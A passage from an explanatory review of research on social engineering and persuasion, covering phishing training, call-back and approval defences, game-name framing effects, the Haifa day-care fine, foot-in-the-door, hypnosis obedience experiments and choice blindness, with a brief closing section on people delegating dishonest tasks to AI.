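| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An email about holidays looks like something an employer would send, and opening it feels like part of the job. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked on at least one of the emails, including hundreds who fell for the eighth after avoiding the first seven.

Few people paid much attention to the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who had received one without finishing it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since people who finished the non-interactive pages did no better afterwards, but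 they couldn't control who finished the training, so the second remains possible.

### Why the results differ

The hospital's 1.7 points and the key experiment's 25 points don't measure quite the same thing. Hospital employees saw the training only if they clicked, so the trained groups included many people who had never seen a training page, as well as those who closed it immediately. The result is a fair estimate of what the programme achieved, but a less useful guide to the effect of reading the material. The telephone test had the opposite bias, because it counted people as warned only if they remembered the leaflet.

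Timing explains some of the rest. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's gains on security tests disappeared after one month in one case and four or five months in others, so employees have time to forget between monthly emails. But the hospital also had compulsory annual training, and employees who had finished it within the past 30 days clicked about as often as those who were more than a year behind. That average could hide a benefit that lasted only a few days, but if forgetting were the whole explanation, the recently trained group should have done at least somewhat better.

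The kind of request also seems to matter. The Twente leaflets described a particular fraud, and the visitor or caller then attempted a very similar one. A stranger asking for a key is also unusual enough that someone who has recently read a warning may stop and think. Nobody can be that suspicious of every email about holidays or parking. The hospital results partly fit this explanation. Training cut clicks on the login email, a familiar type of fraud, by about two-thirds, but had almost no effect on clicks on the vacation policy email. However, it didn't help with the equally typical Outlook password email either, though very few people clicked on that one even without training.

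Some of the benefit may come from the reminder alone. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which trained employees did no better than those who only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again. In an earlier trial with 14,000 employees, Lain's team had found that training made people slightly more likely to click. Reminders are cheap, so an employer could send one shortly before a risky period, such as the week when staff expect emails about a new payroll system. Even after the successful warning at Twente, more than a third of employees were still willing to hand over their keys.

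### Checks that do not depend on spotting the fraud

Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Even a well-trained employee may therefore find nothing wrong with the wording. Some procedures work even when the employee fully believes the story.

One defence is to call back on a known number. An employee who is asked for a password, a payment or confidential data ends the call, finds the supposed caller's number in the organisation's own directory, and rings it to check that the request was genuine. The check works even if the caller has a convincing manner, knows the company well or imitates somebody's voice perfectly. The employee must not use a number that the caller supplied, since an accomplice may answer it.

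The rule also has to cover every request of that type. If staff call back only when a request seems suspicious, the procedure still depends on the judgement it was meant to replace. A good pretext will then prevent the call, as it would have with the employees who gave Bullée's visitors their keys.

A second-person check requires another employee to approve the action before it happens. It works only if that person verifies the request independently. In the hoax calls, several people became involved, but most of them relied on the same caller or on what Summers told them about him. Similarly, a colleague who signs the form after hearing "the director needs this by five" has not verified the request.

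Technical controls can do more, because they don't require the employee to remember a procedure. The telephone attack at Twente would have failed if the computers had blocked programs the university had not approved, even if every employee had believed the caller. Czybik and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction. They also recommend giving each account access only to what its owner needs, so that one mistake exposes less, and requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough. The second proof helps less if it is a code the employee can read out over the telephone, because the attacker can ask for that too.

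Filters could remove some fraudulent emails before anyone sees them, though results so far vary widely. When the researchers tested the Braunschweig university's commercial filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show how often the model would block real messages in an office that receives thousands a day.

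Call-backs and second approvals take time, and busy staff will be tempted to skip them. An organisation can prevent this for some actions by building the check into its systems, such as payment software that releases money only after a second person has logged in and approved it. When staff must do the check themselves, the rule should make no exception for emergencies, because a fraudulent caller can always claim to have one.

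## Framing and small steps

Even without a false identity, a persuader can make an act seem acceptable by giving it a milder name, or use a series of small requests to lead someone to one they would have refused at the start. In some experiments, names clearly change what people do, but in the best-known results the name seems to change what people expect of others rather than what they value. Starting with small requests makes people modestly more likely to agree to ordinary larger ones, but few experiments have tested this with dishonest acts.

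### The Wall Street Game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither is selfish than if both are. The amounts below come from a version that economists ran in Stockholm, when 50 kronor was worth a little under $7. Each player picked A or B without knowing the other's choice.

| | Other player picks A | Other player picks B |
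|---|---|---|
| You pick A | You get 50, they get 50 | You get 5, they get 80 |
| You pick B | You get 80, they get 5 | You get 20, they get 20 |

A player always earns more by picking B. If the other player picks A, B earns 80 instead of 50, and if the other player picks B, it earns 20 instead of 5. But if both pick B, they get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by both picking A. Researchers call picking A "cooperating" and picking B "defecting".

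In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had 48 male American students play seven rounds of a game for money in which they could cooperate or not. They told some students it was called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, and changed nothing else. About a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which lists eleven experiments on the effect of a game's name, puts the difference in this one at 34.6 percentage points.

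A player's reputation, by contrast, barely predicted whether they would cooperate. The researchers had picked students whose acquaintances considered them especially likely to cooperate or especially likely to defect, and the two groups cooperated about equally often in the game.

The economist Johanna Mollerstrom describes two follow-ups in a doctoral thesis. In one, 40 Israeli trainee pilots played either the Bursa Game, named after the stock exchange, or the Kommuna Game, and again cooperated more under the friendlier name, Kommuna. The trainees had expected this, but their flight instructors had expected the name to make no difference. In the other, students who only read about the game also underestimated how much the name would matter.

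A player might have defected in the Wall Street Game because he expected his partner to defect, rather than because the name made him selfish. Someone who believes in treating people fairly may see no duty to give money to a partner he expects to take advantage of him.

### What people want and what they expect

*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a game's name changes what players want or only what they expect. In the first experiment, 448 economics students in Stockholm played one round. 26.4% cooperated when it was called the Stock Market Game, and 44.9% when it was called the Community Game. Mollerstrom was a co-author, and the thesis includes the full paper.

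Some of these students had a partner who made no decision and didn't know there was a game. A computer chose for the partner, cooperating as often as real players had when the game had the same name. With this kind of partner, the name made almost no difference, as 26.8% of students cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 28.7% in the Community Game.

Perhaps the students had cooperated in the Community Game to look good, which is pointless when the partner knows nothing. The researchers tested this with a second experiment in which the passive partner learned what the game was and what the student had chosen, but the name still had no effect.

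In the third experiment, 272 students played in turn. Each second player said what they would do if the first player cooperated and if the first player defected, so they didn't have to guess the first player's choice. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, second players should have repaid cooperation more often in the Community Game, but the word should have made no difference if it only changed their expectations.

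The choice between the two names made almost no difference to how first or second players behaved. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name mainly helps people guess what others will do.

The third experiment leaves some room for doubt. Only about 68 second players played under each name, which is probably too few to rule out an effect as large as the 14-point difference among students at the same school in the first experiment. The researchers also ran it in 2009, after the financial crisis, and they acknowledge that public anger at greedy bankers might have made students less willing to act selfishly in a game called the Stock Market Game.

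Later results are mixed, though several also suggest that expectations matter. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), where some players moved first and others followed, people contributed more when the game was called Wall Street. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' beliefs about one another. Of the eleven experiments in the 2023 list, several found no clear effect and a few found slightly less cooperation under the community name.

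The same paper also reports an experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who could keep 20 points or put some into a shared pot. In a single round, the game's name made no difference to what they gave. But over ten rounds with changing partners, people gave an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. The name mattered most to people who had already shown in a separate test that they cared about others' earnings. Between the first and last rounds, their contributions fell from 76% to 67% of their points in the Community Game and from 49% to 28.5% in the Wall Street Game. So a name may also affect how far people continue to act on values they already have.

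If Ellingsen and colleagues are right, players used the game's name to guess whether the other person would be fair, and the name didn't override anyone's values. Many players seem to follow a rule like "I'll be fair if you are". A caller could use this on a bank clerk by telling her that everyone in her branch reads out addresses. That might work if she withholds them only because she thinks her colleagues do. But she promised never to disclose a record, whatever anyone else does, and the games don't test whether a new name can get people to break that kind of promise.

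### A fine for late parents

People can also come to see breaking an obligation as something they can pay for. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and if parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine after week 16.

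| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness, and removing it didn't bring lateness back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In the better-known one, parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. The fine turned her time into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. Parents kept treating her time as a service after the fine was removed.

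The other explanation, which doesn't involve morality, is that the fine showed parents that the worst penalty for lateness was 10 shekels. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, so before the fine they may have worried that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as expel their child. After the fine ended, they still knew how small the penalty was, which explains why they didn't go back to being punctual.

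Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which of the two explanations is right, although people often repeat only the first. For example, *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, summarises the original study as showing that the fine turned extra care into a commodity. The difference matters here because only the first explanation involves an ethical limit. In the second, parents had been punctual out of caution and learned from the fine that they could relax. Nobody asked the parents, before or after the fine, what they thought about keeping a teacher waiting.

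When a French city later fined late parents, late pick-ups fell, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The city based the fine on the length of the delay and the family's income, and it could still exclude a child. It also explained to parents that lateness caused trouble for staff. Parents therefore had both a moral reason to be on time and a serious penalty to fear, so the city's success doesn't show which explanation was right in Haifa.

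### Ethical fading

The idea that a fine can hide a moral obligation fits a broader theory by business ethics researchers Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick. In *Ethical Fading* (2004), they argued that people can stop seeing the moral side of a decision and treat it as purely practical or financial. People can then do things they would normally condemn and still think of themselves as ethical. The causes include euphemisms and small wrongs repeated until people stop noticing them.

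Bandura's moral disengagement also includes euphemism, but it differs from ethical fading in what the person is aware of. A clerk who discloses a client's record and tells herself he deserves it has found an excuse. If the moral side of the decision has faded, she doesn't think she needs one, because she thinks she is only confirming a few details.

In a 1999 experiment, Tenbrunsel and Messick asked participants to imagine they were managers in a polluting industry whose companies had agreed to reduce emissions. Some faced a small risk of a small fine if they broke the agreement. These participants kept to it less often than those who faced no fine, and were more likely to call the choice a business decision than an ethical one.

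This is better evidence of a moral shift than the day-care study, because the researchers asked people how they saw the decision. The agreement also resembles a stated ethical limit, though an imaginary company had made it. But participants described the decision after making it, and those who had chosen to pollute had a good reason to call it a business decision.

Asking "Is this an ethical decision?" earlier creates a different problem, because the question can remind people of the ethical side and so prevent the effect it is supposed to measure. Researchers could instead ask people to describe the decision in their own words before they make it, then count how many mention anyone it might hurt.

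If ethical fading is common, a reminder at the right moment should help, such as a note beside the clerk's telephone saying that reading out any detail, even an address, counts as disclosure. The honesty oaths give some indirect support for this, since the most effective one named the exact act. However, naming the act might also have worked by making people feel worse about lying, even if they already knew it was wrong.

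### A small request first

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique in 1966, and Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* examines them critically. In the first experiment, a caller from an invented consumer group phoned women in Palo Alto, California. Three days later he called again and asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to list her household products.

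| First call | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| Asked her to answer survey questions, then put them to her | 52.8% |
| Asked whether she would answer questions, but put none to her | 33.3% |
| Described the group without asking for anything | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

Answering the questions had a much larger effect than just agreeing to answer them. With about 36 women in each group, the difference between 33.3% and 22% is four people and could easily be due to chance.

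In the second experiment, researchers visited 112 people at home and asked most of them for a small favour, such as putting a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window. Two weeks later, someone else asked them to allow a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front garden. Of those first asked to display the small sign, 76% agreed, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had received no earlier request.

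The first favour didn't have to concern the same issue. Freedman and Fraser first asked other people to display a "Keep California Beautiful" sign, or to sign a petition about beauty or safe driving, and 47% of them later agreed to the huge sign. This suggests that a small favour may do more than commit someone to a cause. The researchers thought it might lead people to start seeing themselves as the sort of person who helps.

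Macmillan Learning points out that the 1966 paper never reports how many people agreed to the small requests in the second experiment. Its results include everyone the researchers approached, even those who said no. This is the fairer way to compare the groups, even in a study of what happens after people say yes, because people who agree to a small request are probably more agreeable to begin with. Leaving out those who refused would have made the technique look more powerful than it was.

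Researchers have never again found a foot-in-the-door effect as large as the original. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated one of the original experiments in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013, people in general had become less willing to comply. This decline may have more to do with how people feel about letting strangers into their homes than with the technique.

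*Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, which combined many earlier experiments, also reports a small effect. Even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the larger one was 0.17. That is roughly the difference between 42% and 58% of people saying yes, which would still help a fraudster who makes hundreds of calls.

The same analysis found that the technique works only when the request is for a good cause. The results are therefore hard to apply directly to Milgram's 15-volt steps or to the hoax calls, because the experiments asked people to do something generous rather than wrong. A harmful request can also seem generous if the persuader presents it as help. The restaurant managers thought they were helping the police, and Milgram's participants thought they were helping science. Still, the road-sign experiment can't show that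 doing a small favour makes people more willing to hurt a stranger.

### Dishonesty that grows

Experiments on lying and cheating come closer to testing ethical limits, but some of the best-known papers can't be used as evidence. A 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly when they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The journal *PNAS* retracted it in 2021, after the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in the paper's car-mileage experiment. Dan Ariely, the co-author who had obtained the data from an insurance company, denied fabricating them.

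In 2023, after an investigation at Harvard, journals retracted several more papers by another co-author, Francesca Gino, including one on cheating and creativity. Gino also denies falsifying data. The trials of honesty oaths don't depend on any of these papers.

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues tested whether people cheat more if the temptation grows gradually. Participants did several rounds of a task in which they could earn extra money by cheating. For some, the amount at stake rose a little each round, while for others it jumped to the highest level at the end. Those whose stakes rose gradually cheated more in the last round and were more willing to justify what they had done.

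Milgram's experiments lacked this comparison, because nobody in them began with a dangerous shock. The result suggests that a gradual approach matters as well as the size of the final temptation. But the people who approached it gradually may also have learned in the earlier rounds that they could cheat without getting caught. As with the day-care parents, it is hard to tell whether their scruples weakened or they discovered that nothing bad would happen.

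Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues (2016) found that lies can grow even when the temptation stays the same. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, volunteers looked at a photo of a jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse view, on how much money it held. In some rounds, volunteers earned more if they misled their partner, and their exaggerations grew as those rounds went on. When lying helped only the partner and cost the volunteers money, they still lied, but the lies didn't grow.

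The researchers scanned some volunteers' brains during the task. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as people repeated self-serving lies. Larger drops tended to come before larger increases in lying. Garrett and colleagues concluded that people get used to the discomfort that would otherwise limit their dishonesty. That is plausible, but the amygdala responds to many things, and a weaker response there doesn't prove that someone feels less guilty. Ariely also co-authored this study, which is not one of the retracted papers.

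Nobody in the penny experiment urged the volunteers to lie more. If dishonesty can grow like this outside the laboratory, a persuader may only have to talk someone into the first small lie. Someone who has falsely told a customer that a delivery is "nearly ready" might then invent a shipping date without further encouragement.

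## Suggestion: hypnosis and swapped survey answers

Hypnosis is the best-known form of suggestion, and in films such as *The Manchurian Candidate* it turns people into assassins. Experiments once seemed to show that hypnosis could make people do dangerous things, but researchers then found that people pretending to be hypnotised did the same things. Secretly changing people's survey answers is a less famous form of suggestion, with a surprisingly large effect. When Swedish researchers reversed people's answers to a survey about morality, many defended the opposite of what they had marked, though nobody tested whether they would also act on those views.

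### Snakes and acid

*Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965) describes experiments that L. W. Rowland ran in 1939. Rowland asked two deeply hypnotised people to pick up a large rattlesnake, telling them it was a coil of rope. One reached for it and hit a pane of invisible glass, while the other came out of hypnosis and refused. Two more people reached for the snake even though Rowland did not disguise it. Two people also threw sulphuric acid at an assistant's face when told to, knowing that it was dangerous. Rowland then asked 42 people who were not hypnotised to pick up the snake, and all but one were too frightened to go near the snake's box.

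In 1952 P. C. Young reported similar results. Seven of eight hypnotised people handled snakes and threw nitric acid, though they recoiled from the idea when awake.

Rowland and Young put strong pressure on the hypnotised people and much less on the others. The pressure alone might explain why people did under hypnosis what they refused to do without it, so these may not be the clear overrides they appear to be.

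### Pretending to be hypnotised

Martin Orne and Frederick Evans repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney in 1960. They chose six students who could enter deep hypnosis and six who hadn't responded to it in at least two long sessions. Evans told the second six to pretend to be hypnotised and try to fool an experienced hypnotist, but didn't mention snakes or acid. Orne, the hypnotist, didn't know which students were pretending, so he had to treat them all alike.

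Each student sat in front of a box with a window and took out a coin, a piece of chalk, a harmless lizard and a harmless snake. An assistant in thick gloves then put in a red-bellied black snake, whose untreated bite can kill, and Orne told the student to pick it up. Anyone who reached for it hit a sheet of glass that had slid silently across the window.

Next, Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a dish and let the student watch it dissolve a halfpenny for about a minute. He told the student to take the coin out with a bare hand and plunge the hand straight into soapy water. While Orne washed the student's hand, the researchers swapped the real acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne then said the student was furious with the assistant for causing all this, and ordered the student to throw the acid in the assistant's face.

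Orne and Evans also tested students who were awake and not pretending, and varied how strongly Orne conveyed that he expected them to obey.

| Group | What Orne's manner conveyed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised students | He expected them to obey | Five did all three dangerous tasks |
| Six students pretending to be hypnotised | He expected them to obey | All six did all three |
| Six students awake, who knew they were a comparison group | He expected them to obey | Five did both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
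| Six other students awake | He expected them to refuse | Three reached for the snake, and one did both acid tasks |
| Five of the hypnotised students, awake the next day | He didn't necessarily expect them to obey | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid, and another took out the coin |

The sixth hypnotised student became upset at the sight of the lizard and never reached the dangerous tasks.

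Young's result held up, but it was no longer evidence that hypnosis has a special effect. If hypnosis can make people do what they would otherwise refuse, hypnotised people should do things that others refuse under the same pressure. But the students who were pretending to be hypnotised did everything the hypnotised students did.

The pretenders may have obeyed because refusing would have given them away. But the students in the third group had nobody to fool, and five of the six still put a hand into acid and threw what they had seen as acid at a man's face. Orne's manner seems to have mattered much more than hypnosis. Only one student in the fourth group did the acid tasks, although Orne asked for the same things and stressed the danger at least as much.

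The experiment doesn't prove that hypnosis has no effect. Almost everyone obeyed when Orne expected them to, so hypnosis had little room to increase obedience. The hypnotised students also said they had felt more passive and less worried about the consequences than they did when awake the next day. Hypnosis may have made the tasks less unpleasant, even if people would have done them anyway. Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis can lead people to harm others, and left the burden of proof on those who believe it can.

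They also tried leaving out the harmless objects and animals, which might have worked like the small first requests in foot-in-the-door experiments. Two of six students still reached for the snake and threw the acid, so at least some people didn't need to start with harmless tasks. But the two researchers had misunderstood each other about the purpose of this group, and Orne pressed some of its members harder than others, so we can't tell from the result whether starting with harmless tasks made people more obedient.

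### What the students thought was happening

Almost all the students who obeyed said afterwards that they had felt safe because they believed responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Some assumed that the snake had no fangs or venom, doubted that the liquid was acid even as they put a hand into it, or thought the assistant would duck in time. One decided that the assistant was an illusion created with mirrors.

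If the students believed at the time that the tasks were safe, they weren't overriding an ethical limit. A student may firmly believe that it is wrong to throw acid at people and still take part in what looks like elaborate theatre. As with Milgram's questionnaires, people who had just thrown acid at someone had a good reason to say they had known it was safe. But Orne's colleagues gave the students' account some support. He showed several members of the university's staff the same tasks outside any formal experiment, and he could not persuade any of them to do even the least objectionable one, taking the coin out of the acid.

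Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Demand characteristics in psychological research* traces the idea of demand characteristics to Orne, who thought that most participants want the study to succeed and try to be "good subjects". He had once looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He gave them a stack of pages of random digits and told them to add up the rows, then tear each finished page into at least 32 pieces. They kept going for longer than the experimenters were willing to watch.

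This makes it hard to study wrongdoing in a laboratory. An experimenter who asks for something dreadful implies by asking that it can't be as dreadful as it looks. Orne made this point about Milgram's experiments too, in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* (1972). He added that a dishonest person could exploit people's trust in experimenters by inventing an experiment. This would be an ordinary pretext and wouldn't require hypnosis.

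### Cases outside the laboratory

Orne concluded that only a situation which people don't regard as an experiment could settle the question, and few researchers can ethically arrange one. Milton Kline came fairly close when he had a hypnotised lawyer expose himself in what seemed to be a public place, while the police kept the public away. Only some hypnotists could get the lawyer to do it. But he had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law, so he may also have trusted somebody to protect him. Kline's result, like Young's, is hard to interpret without knowing what an unhypnotised lawyer would have done under equal pressure.

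Real crimes are no easier to interpret. Orne knew of one documented case in which someone robbed a bank after a hypnotist suggested it. The robber had a long, intense relationship with the hypnotist and suffered from delusions, and either might explain the crime. The court convicted the hypnotist as an accomplice without deciding whether hypnosis had caused the robbery.

The argument had also become impossible to settle because each side could explain away any result. When a hypnotised person refused to do something wrong, believers could say that the hypnosis wasn't deep enough. When someone obeyed, sceptics could say that he had secretly wanted to do it. Orne saw this problem, but his conclusion has a similar weakness. He wrote that hypnosis can't compel people to do what they would not "ordinarily" do, but he counted as ordinary anything they might do under everyday social pressure. Milgram's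 experiments showed how far people will go under such pressure, so Orne's conclusion rules out very little.

His comparison with alcohol is more useful. Someone who has had one drink may behave badly mainly because being "drunk" is an excuse, and being hypnotised can be one too. A person who believes the hypnotist is in control can do something tempting or shameful and hold the hypnotist responsible, which Bandura calls displacement of responsibility. On this view, the public's belief in the power of hypnosis is more dangerous than hypnosis itself. Nobody had hypnotised Walter Nix, but he similarly testified that the hoax caller "had control of his mind".

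### What hypnosis researchers think now

That belief is still common. *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion* (Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of students in four countries in which 44% agreed that a deeply hypnotised person is "robot-like" and goes along with whatever the hypnotist suggests.

Lynn and colleagues regard this as a myth, and have good evidence. In a 1985 experiment, researchers told participants that they could become deeply absorbed in suggestions and still resist them, and the participants then resisted 95% of the suggestions. The formal procedure for hypnotising people also makes little difference to how they respond. People who go through it typically respond to one and a half or two more suggestions on a 12-item test than people who receive the same suggestions without it, and two studies found no difference.

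Still, not all hypnotised people are faking. When participants thought they were alone with a tape recording, the suggestible ones kept responding to it, while those told to fake hypnosis responded less. Many people really feel that their arm is rising by itself. But how involuntary it feels depends on what they expected of hypnosis, so someone who expects to lose control may feel that they have.

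The tests mostly use harmless suggestions, such as a stiff arm or an imaginary colour. They show that people can resist, but not how many would resist a suggestion to do something wrong. The evidence doesn't support the claim, in a table in a Macmillan textbook, that hypnotised people "fully adhere to their usual values". Even without hypnosis, most of the Amsterdam students wrote a letter urging their friends to take part in a dangerous experiment, and there is no reason to think that hypnosis would have made them more principled.

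### Survey answers that changed sides

A persuader can also use suggestion by telling people what they think. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photos of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one, then sometimes handed them the other photo as though they had picked it. Many didn't notice, and explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

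Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the idea to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor everyone's email to combat crime and terrorism.

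The trick used a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page of the questionnaire. The slip carried some of the statements and covered versions of them with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard to fill in the second one, the slip stuck to a stickier patch there and came off the page. On turning back to the first page, the participant saw their own marks beside the opposite statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

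The researchers asked each person to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them. Before each explanation, the experimenter summed up the answer in a question such as "So you do agree that...?" The table shows how many reversals people caught.

| Type of statement | Noticed at once | Said later that something had seemed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
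| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Those who noticed nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

Accepting an answer on a form is easy, so Hall and colleagues also measured how people defended it. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed, and judged on the same nine-point scale what each speaker seemed to believe. Their ratings closely matched the reversed answers, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers. The stronger the agreement shown by the altered mark, the more strongly people defended it. By the strictest measure, in which all three raters had to agree, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

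Embarrassment probably explains little of this. The researchers had said they would not judge anyone's opinions, and ticking the wrong box is an easy mistake to make. Participants also seemed truly surprised when they learned about the slip of paper. The experimenter's summary may have made the printed answer harder to question, but participants supplied all the arguments for it themselves.

### How long the new opinion lasts

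In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) describe how they tried to change people's voting intentions during the 2010 Swedish election. They asked participants which side they supported and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided left from right. While each person filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original by sleight of hand. Among 113 people who received altered forms, an average of 6.8 answers per person had been changed. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain.

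The experimenter then added up the answers to show which side the person favoured, and 92% of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position. When they marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side favoured by the false total, compared with 1.7 millimetres in a group with unaltered answers. The paper reports that 48% of those with altered forms were open to changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one side to the other, while 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided and 6% went from being undecided to supporting a side.

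A voter whose questionnaire shows her agreeing with the other side on ten issues out of twelve has a good reason to think again, and her only mistake is to trust that the answers are her own. About half of the people who didn't change their minds gave their political identity or past votes as the reason.

The effect doesn't appear in every study. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so they may have partly registered that the answer was wrong.

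The Swedish voters learned about the trick straight away, so the experiment couldn't show whether their new opinions would have lasted. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people weren't told until a week later. The 140 participants rated political statements on a tablet, which moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out their displayed answers, while the other half also explained them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations.

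When the participants rated the statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The change was considerably larger among those who had explained their supposed views. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. In an earlier study of faces, by Taya and colleagues in 2014, the effect was only temporary. People came to like the faces they had falsely "chosen", but the preference was gone a week later.

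### Weak opinions or loyalty to one's own words

One explanation is that people hold many of their stated moral opinions only weakly, which makes them easy to reverse, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in the park were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was extreme. But reversing an extreme answer also moves it further, from 9 to 1 instead of from 6 to 4, which makes the change easier to spot. Even at the ends of the scale, people missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing, and neither were the Swedish voters who described themselves as politically engaged or certain.

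A person can also care about an issue and see good arguments on both sides. Someone who worries about both terrorism and privacy could argue sincerely for or against monitoring email, depending on which side she thought she had chosen. Her opinion would be easy to reverse, but she wouldn't be indifferent.

The other explanation is that people defend whatever they believe they said. On this account, when someone asks for their reasons, they look at the answer in front of them, assume they had a reason for it, and work out what it must have been, rather than recalling a stored opinion. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that this is why false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

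A study of eyewitnesses supports this explanation. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers then altered some of their answers. When people accepted an alteration, 68% of their later answers about the film moved towards the false version. They seem to have treated what they thought they had said as evidence. They can't have been changing an opinion, because the questions were about what had happened.

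The larger effect of explaining an answer is harder to interpret, because arguing for a position can make it more convincing even to someone who knows it isn't theirs. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which people who argued for a prediction as a role-play came to believe it more than people who didn't argue for it. So some of the week-long change may have come from arguing, regardless of what people believed about their earlier answers. But arguing can't explain why the participants who only read out the false answers also changed.

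Demand characteristics might explain part of the effect. Participants who remembered telling an experimenter that they supported a policy may have repeated the answer a week later to seem consistent. A later anonymous survey that seemed unrelated to the first would be a better test.

Both explanations are probably right to some extent. People seem to use their supposed answers as evidence of what they think, and the false evidence has the most influence when they have little other evidence. A voter who has supported the same party for twenty years has plenty, but most people have much less evidence of their own view on whether morality should vary between cultures, one of the principles in the park survey.

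### From opinions to actions

The participants in these surveys changed what they said about government surveillance or fuel taxes, and some changed how they planned to vote, but none of them did anything wrong. "The government should be allowed to monitor email" is also a view about public policy rather than a limit on the speaker's own conduct, such as "I will never read someone else's email".

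A limit like that may be harder to reverse. The bank clerk has signed her promise and keeps it every working day, so she has far more evidence of her own position than someone who ticked a box five minutes ago. A caller who tells her, "You said last week that addresses were fine", is trying something like the Swedish trick, but he has no page in her handwriting to convince her. He might do better if he had got into her email account and could show her a message she had apparently sent.

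Researchers could test whether the trick can change behaviour. They could ask people whether it is wrong to keep money paid to them by mistake, reverse the answers of a randomly chosen half, and have everyone explain their answers. A week later, they would pay everyone slightly too much for taking part. If more people in the reversed group kept the extra money, the false answer would have affected what they did as well as what they said.

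## AI as adviser, supervisor and delegate

An AI system can contribute to someone's wrongdoing without deceiving them, by advising it, ordering it as their supervisor, or carrying it out on their instructions. In experiments, advice to lie for money made people lie more, whether an AI or a person had written it. People were less willing to treat someone unfairly on an AI's orders than on a human's. Handing a task over to a machine had the largest effect. Nearly everyone was honest when they did the task themselves, but few were when they only had to set the machine a goal.

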